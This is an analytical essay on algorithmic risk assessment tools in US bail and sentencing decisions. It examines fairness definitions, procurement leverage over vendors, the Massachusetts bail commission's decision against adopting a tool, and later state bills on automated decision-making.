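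No tool can meet every definition of fairness when the groups differ, so someone has to choose among them. Bavitz and colleagues considered this a moral and policy question that governments could not leave to developers. They gave the example of a tool that is as racially biased as existing practice but results in fewer defendants overall being denied bail. They did not say whether a state should keep such a tool, and wanted the public to debate it. Barabas and colleagues had likewise asked Massachusetts to develop fairness criteria before it adopted a tool. A state that has chosen its definition before buying can make it a condition of the contract. If it waits, the vendor can choose whichever measure its product already passes.

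### From standards to a ban on purchase

Counties would waste effort if each worked through these questions alone. The Berkman Klein Center retrospective of July 2018 outlines a shared approach. Experts would write technical standards for transparency, bias reduction, and explainable results. Auditors would then certify the products that complied, and procurement rules would bar governments from buying any others. The ban would give vendors a commercial reason to meet the standards.

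The project team expected certification to be especially difficult because these systems are complex and opaque. As the fairness example shows, an auditor would also have to choose a definition of bias before certifying a tool as unbiased. The California finding on COMPAS suggests that a certificate would also have to name the population on which the auditor tested the tool. A national seal of approval that left out the definition or the population could mislead a generalist buyer.

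Certification was still missing eight years later, at least in the market that *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined. Agencies there relied on certificates for a company's general practices, but had none for a model's behavior, bias or suitability for a particular use, so they depended on what vendors chose to report. The researchers reviewed 39 completed copies of a questionnaire from the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments. Vendors gave no performance results in 21 of them, including 18 that named a metric but gave no number. 22 of the 39 received the lowest score for their answers on training data. The researchers advised the coalition not to base a quality certification on vendors' answers alone.

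### How much power buyers have

Bavitz and his co-authors relied heavily on the government's purchasing power. Coglianese and Lampmann supported this approach, adding that officials can change a contract without waiting for legislation, adapt it to one agency's needs, and perhaps influence the wider market. In California cities that required public construction to meet a voluntary energy standard, more private construction companies also complied with it. Coglianese and Lampmann also cited research by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who found that governments did not always give in to vendors' wishes for secrecy. Making vendors mark the specific passages they considered secret often reduced overly broad claims.

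Johnson and colleagues' interviews with 19 employees in seven American cities, held between December 2023 and June 2024, are less encouraging. Vendors often cited intellectual property when they refused basic requests. Some would not break down accuracy by demographic group, which a buyer needs to compare error rates. One IT director rejected a product because the vendor called its performance figures "proprietary", which she could do because city policy required an AI review. Elsewhere reviewers had no such authority, and cities bought from vendors that had not met their standards. Disclosure requirements therefore have little effect unless someone has the authority to refuse a purchase.

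The same researchers found that cities acquired most of their AI without formal bidding. Employees used purchasing cards for cheap products, signed up for free services, accepted donations or joined another government's contract. Vendors also added AI features to software that cities already had. Contract reforms do not cover most of these acquisitions. A statewide court tool is more likely to be bought through a formal process, but courts may still use it in a way its developer did not intend, as Wisconsin's courts did with COMPAS.

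Having few vendors to choose from weakens buyers further. Participants in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of British local government, described a small number of specialist providers, and one said councils were "at the mercy of vendors to an extent". The municipalities with voting machines were in a similar position. A state buying for all its courts may have more leverage than a city or council, so the buyers Bavitz had in mind probably face less difficulty than these studies suggest.

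Vendors have reasons not to disclose information about their products, and a contract cannot always overcome them. Some told Kuehnert and colleagues that competitors could use public records requests to obtain anything they wrote to a government. Others had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data had gone into it. A disclosure clause cannot make these vendors provide information they don't have, though a government could refuse to buy their products.

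In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) raised the more basic objection that decisions about a system's goals and errors are policy, and that purchasing is the wrong process for making policy even when the buyer is well informed. Procurement law promotes values such as price, competition and fair bidding. It generally lets only losing competitors challenge a decision, and federal law exempts contracts from the public notice and comment that new rules usually require. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had deliberated about how COMPAS used gender. They wanted agencies to adopt such systems through a process with expert advice, public participation and stated reasons.

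Bavitz and colleagues had accepted part of this argument a year earlier, when they called fairness a policy question and asked for public debate. But they addressed their four questions mainly to procurement officials, who don't have to hold a debate before an ordinary purchase. A state could combine the two approaches by settling its goals and definition of fairness in public, then binding the vendor to them by contract. This would take longer than an ordinary purchase, and the state would still need staff who could tell whether the vendor had complied.

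## Who should test these systems, and who should be heard before they are used?

In 2017 the Massachusetts Senate tried to require a risk assessment tool and leave the public questions about it for later. Senate Bill 2185, which it passed on October 27, directed the state's pretrial services to "create or choose" a tool to help judges decide whom to release before trial. The bill's one sentence on bias required pretrial services to test and validate the tool within the state, which means checking its predictions against what happened to defendants there. In an open letter sent thirteen days after the Senate passed the bill, Barabas and colleagues called its treatment of bias cursory.

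They asked for study before any mandate or, "at the very least", before anyone developed, bought or used a particular tool. The fallback is much weaker, because once a statute orders officials to adopt a tool, study can improve their choice but can no longer lead them to do without one.

### The tests in the letter

The signatories asked for tools to be validated in each jurisdiction by comparing their predictions with recorded results such as reconvictions and missed hearings. They also wanted regular tests of whether a tool's errors fell more heavily on one race or gender. Outside researchers would get the data and algorithms they needed to run such tests. An independent group, "possibly a standing commission", would review the results at regular intervals.

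Researchers need data on scores and outcomes to calculate error rates, and access to the algorithm to help find out why the errors occur. Eight months later, the Berkman Klein Center team reported an "immense appetite" among researchers for both, but expected that its public database of tools would in most cases not include the tools themselves.

Missing data also limits validation, a problem the letter did not discuss. Courts can observe missed hearings only among the defendants they release. A study of those defendants gives no direct evidence about the people judges kept in jail, some of whom might have returned to court if released.

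The proposed review group would have included statisticians, criminologists, and pretrial and probation workers. Some of those workers might have come from the offices that run the tool, in which case the review would not have been an independent audit, meaning one done by people who neither sell nor run the tool. The signatories did not list defendants, defense lawyers or residents of heavily policed neighborhoods. They designed the group to check statistics, and it would have been poorly suited to debating whether the state should use the tool.

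### What Massachusetts decided about bail

The two chambers dropped the mandate during negotiations. State senator Will Brownsberger writes in *Bail Reform in the Criminal Justice Package* that the Senate had begun with an "elaborate new road map" for bail decisions. The final text was much closer to the House bill, which wrote the *Brangan* ruling into statute. The letter may have contributed to this outcome, but the House's preference for a simpler bill could explain it on its own.

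The law of April 2018 instead created a commission to evaluate the bail system, including the possible use of risk assessment. Lawmakers gave it until June 30, 2019, and later extended the deadline to the end of that year. They reserved seats for legislators, judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, the probation commissioner and an appointee of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), but not for a statistician. The members met six times and heard presentations from two specialists, Colin Doyle of Harvard Law School and Gina Vincent of the University of Massachusetts Medical School.

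In the Massachusetts Legislature's *Final Report of the Special Commission to Evaluate Policies and Procedures* (2019), the commission said it "does not recommend the use of risk assessment tools at this time", mainly because the state had little to gain. Other places had adopted tools because they jailed many people before trial and their judges decided inconsistently. In Massachusetts, judges in the district and Boston municipal courts jailed only about 9% of defendants before trial in 2016, and 86% of those released made all their court dates.

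The commissioners also objected to the available products because many relied on arrest data, which may be biased, and many vendors did not reveal their methods. State law bars judges from considering danger when they set bail, so a suitable tool would have had to predict only missed court dates.

The commission had good reason to conclude that a tool could not reduce detention much where detention was already low. It had less support for saying that judges "appear to be making good determinations", because statewide averages cannot show whether judges treat similar defendants alike. Its own figures gave some reason for doubt. Among defendants who had to post bail, 19.1% of non-white defendants faced amounts above $5,000, compared with 11.3% of white defendants. The comparison did not account for differences in the charges, so it does not prove bias, but it is a reason to do the kind of testing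 that the 2017 letter called for with software.

Massachusetts would have struggled to carry out that testing. The courts' data divided defendants only into "white" and "non-white". Criminal records also made it hard to tell a defendant who had skipped a hearing from one who had failed to pay a fine on time. Some defendants had a default on their record because another county was holding them on the day of the hearing. A tool trained on those records would partly have predicted poverty and clerical practice, and a validation study using the same records could have missed the problem. The commission recommended fixing the records, which any future tool would need.

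The decision also left open whether existing practice was good enough. After *Brangan*, the share of defendants whom judges held on bail fell from 7.8% to 6.9%, but the share held without bail rose from 3.0% to 3.7%, so the combined share barely changed, from 10.8% to 10.6%. Atara Rich-Shea, who ran the Massachusetts Bail Fund and sat on the commission, welcomed its position on risk assessment tools. But WGBH's *State commission recommends keeping cash bail in Massachusetts at least for now* (2020) quoted her as saying that the "culture shift" reformers wanted had not happened in the courts.

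### Testing the judges as well as the software

Massachusetts was studying tools that its judges did not yet use in bail decisions. States that had already adopted such tools had evidence of how judges respond to a score.

Kentucky passed a law in 2011 requiring pretrial release for defendants who posed a low risk of flight or danger, and its courts adopted a tool to help identify them. Bavitz and colleagues drew on a December 2017 study by Megan Stevenson of George Mason University, who examined the results. She found that Black and white defendants gained about equally within each county, but release rates rose more for white defendants statewide because judges in counties with a high proportion of white defendants relaxed their bail practices more.

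An invented example with two counties shows how this can happen:

| | County X | County Y | Both counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Black defendants | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Release rate before the tool | 60% for both groups | 60% for both groups | 60% for both groups |
| Release rate after the tool | 70% for both groups | 62% for both groups | 68% for white defendants, 63% for Black defendants |

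Neither county treats the two groups differently, but when the counties are combined, there is a gap of five percentage points between the groups. An auditor who studied only one county would miss it.

Kentucky could respond because its pretrial services office had collected data and tracked the results. In 2017 the state required release without money bail for everyone charged with a low-level crime whom the tool rated low or moderate risk. Bavitz and colleagues thought this might reduce the differences between counties. It would do so by taking the decision away from judges, which fits awkwardly with the 2017 letter's description of confinement decisions as "non-delegable". A defender of the letter might accept the rule because it could only free people, but the score alone still determined the outcome in some cases.

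Judges in Santa Cruz County, California, could overrule the tool, and they did so mostly to detain people it recommended releasing. Human Rights Watch, which opposes these tools, reported that in 2015 the judges agreed with 84% of its recommendations to detain but only 47% of its recommendations to release. Suppose a tool recommended detaining 400 of 1,000 defendants and releasing the other 600. If judges agreed with it at the Santa Cruz rates, and every disagreement led to the opposite result, they would detain 654 people.

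The judges may have had information about those defendants that the tool lacked, and the percentages do not show how many people they would have jailed without it. But the percentages do show that officials cannot predict a tool's effect on the jail population from its recommendations alone. To measure that effect, a court has to record each recommendation alongside the judge's decision, and preferably the reason for any difference.

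Bavitz and colleagues recommended clear guidance and repeated training for judges, and wanted academics and journalists involved in the testing. They called these outsiders "neutral", which is too strong a word given that scholars disputed ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. The better reason to involve outsiders is that they aren't selling a product or defending a program.

Local testing becomes expensive when every county chooses its own tool. California had nearly a dozen pretrial tools in use across its 58 counties in 2017. That year, a working group set up by the state's judiciary recommended replacing money bail with a validated tool whose factors and algorithm are open to view. It also recommended specialized assessments for sexual assault and partner violence cases, where a general tool may predict badly. The group insisted that a tool show no implicit or explicit bias, but Bavitz and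 colleagues pointed out that it did not specify the baseline for measuring bias.

### When a hearing comes after the decision

Pennsylvania consulted the public, with discouraging results. A 2010 mandate required the state's sentencing commission to build a tool that would help reduce incarceration. The commission held open hearings from an early stage, but so few people came that it had to extend the deadlines for comments. Strong opposition appeared only as the vote approached in June 2018, and the commission postponed the vote until December.

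Opponents objected that the tool used only facts a defendant could not change, such as age, gender and past convictions. Everyone under 25 received the same weight for age, whatever their temperament. A juvenile conviction counted against a person no matter how long ago it was or what the person had done since. Critics also argued that past convictions reflected racist policing, and the Barristers' Association of Philadelphia, a group of African-American lawyers, testified that using such data "bakes the discrimination in the cake".

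The commission had studied the tool's racial effects and tried to address them by replacing arrests with convictions in the data. It also maintained that the tool underestimated reoffending by African-American offenders. But some of the groups that testified had not heard that convictions had replaced arrests. Bavitz and colleagues thought this showed how hard it is to win community support. Better publicity would have corrected that misunderstanding, but it would not have answered people who thought a sentence should never depend on age or a juvenile record.

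Witnesses could ask for different inputs or more time, but they testified after the 2010 statute had required the commission to produce a tool. The commission approved a version in September 2019. The Massachusetts bail commission, by contrast, was told only to evaluate the potential of risk assessment, so it was free to advise against it, which it did three months later. Public comment is more likely to affect whether a government uses a tool if the government can still refuse it.

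California's voters had the power to decide on a law the state had passed to end cash bail and assess most defendants with risk tools. Both civil rights groups and law enforcement objected to the law. At the end of 2019, it was on hold for a referendum, according to the Massachusetts Legislature commission, and voters rejected it in November 2020. Because the ballot question combined the end of cash bail with the use of risk tools, the result does not show what voters thought of the tools.

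Bavitz and colleagues called for "sustained engagement" with affected communities, particularly minority communities, but did not design a process for it. They pointed to Oakland, where a privacy commission held open hearings and published reports on equipment the city wanted to use. They also discussed a 2018 proposal by the AI Now Institute, a research group affiliated with New York University, to let the public take part before, during and after an agency's assessment of a system. They considered the proposal a useful start and concentrated on what buyers should ask about a tool. They left open who would convene the public and whether an agency would have to change its plans in response to what it heard.

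### The case against adopting the tools

Some critics would use a hearing to oppose any such tool. Bavitz and colleagues reported that Human Rights Watch called in 2017 for governments to abandon algorithmic risk assessment because it might be impossible to remove the racial bias. That argument alone would also count against judges, since it may be impossible to remove their bias too. It is more persuasive when a tool would make bias harder to challenge, as a secret tool would, or when a state has no data to compare the tool with its judges.

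Five of the letter's signatories raised a different objection in *Interventions over Predictions*, their separate paper on the purpose of risk assessment. A prediction that someone will miss court does not explain why. One defendant may forget the date, and another may have no way to get there. A text message might help the first and a bus ticket the second, while a "high risk" label could send both to jail. Validating the tool would not expose this mistake, because a tool can predict missed hearings accurately while the court responds to them badly.

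Massachusetts took some steps in this direction without adopting a tool. Brownsberger wrote that the 2018 law set up a pretrial services division to help defendants return to court. The trial court was also piloting text reminders, and the bail commission recommended evaluating them. A court could test reminders without scoring anyone by sending them to some defendants and not others, then comparing attendance. The 2017 letter included a similar request, that guidance to judges reflect research on which conditions of release lower which risks.

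The Berkman Klein Center team conceded much of this criticism in July 2018. It admitted that its safeguards were modest and that a proper evaluation might require "more radical re-imaginings" of government's role. The alternatives it mentioned included systems that look for causes as well as correlations, and uses of software that go beyond judging whether someone belongs in jail. The team deserves credit for the concession, but a state could still follow the whole testing scheme without considering those alternatives.

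### A commission for the rest of state government

The bail commission covered one type of decision. In 2019, Representative Sean Garballey's H.2701 and its Senate counterpart, S.1876, proposed another commission to study automated decision systems throughout state government and recommend rules for them. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2019) told lawmakers that government bodies in the state were already experimenting with such systems. It said the juvenile probation system and the Disabled Persons Protection Commission used risk assessment, and warned that people affected by a tool might not know it existed.

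Bavitz supported the bills at the October 1 hearing, arguing that they would help secure due process, which is hard for people to claim against a system they have never heard of. The bills would have let the commission examine trade secret claims, but he cautioned that such claims "may impact (or impede) the Commission in carrying out its mandate". Wisconsin's highest court could not find out how COMPAS worked, so a study commission with no power to compel answers could expect even less from a vendor.

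Some arguments came from witnesses other than Bavitz. In Elizabeth Strassner's account, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research group in Washington, objected to tools that use age and sex because two people accused of the same crime might receive different outcomes. The Massachusetts Law Reform Institute brought up *Loomis*. Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School praised the "look before you leap" approach as likely to encourage innovation. According to Strassner, the bills' supporters in general asked for public engagement, especially with people directly affected by the systems.

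The proposal repeatedly won committee approval and then stalled. The House bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing a commission on automated decision-making, artificial intelligence, transparency, fairness* (2019), received a favorable report in December 2019 and another in May 2020, which sent it to the House Committee on Ways and Means. The session ended in January 2021 with no further action. A committee approved a new version in February 2022, but Athol Daily News reported that it never reached final passage.

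Massachusetts lawmakers tried again in 2023 with *An Act establishing a commission on automated decision-making by government*. At the July hearing, Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts said this was the third session in which the committee had considered such a bill. Crockford was still arguing that the state could get a clearer picture of which systems its government used. A new draft replaced the bill in August, and its recorded history also ends at Ways and Means.

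By 2026 much of the attention in Massachusetts had moved to the companies that build advanced AI. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August that the state Senate had voted to make leading developers undergo independent reviews of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The House and the governor had yet to agree. Those reviews would not examine how a state agency uses a score. The state also had its own AI assistant, which handled residents' data, and *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool* (Smith, 2026) reported on October 20 that lawmakers were still weighing bills on AI and data privacy.

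On August 4 of that year, Representative Erika Uyterhoeven filed a bill that comes closer to what Bavitz and his co-authors wanted. *An Act establishing the Massachusetts Digital Commonwealth* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026) would give residents a right to know when an AI system plays a substantial part in a serious decision about them, including decisions in criminal justice. An independent public authority would audit how systems perform for different groups of residents, and a test run only under the vendor's own conditions would not count as an audit. A community advisory board would report on how residents experience these systems.

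The bill is also meant to do this without forcing vendors to disclose trade secrets, training data or the internal design of their models. Auditors would therefore have to work mainly from a system's outputs. They could still compare error rates between groups and see what happens when one input changes, but they could not insist on inspecting the algorithm, which the 2017 letter would have allowed.
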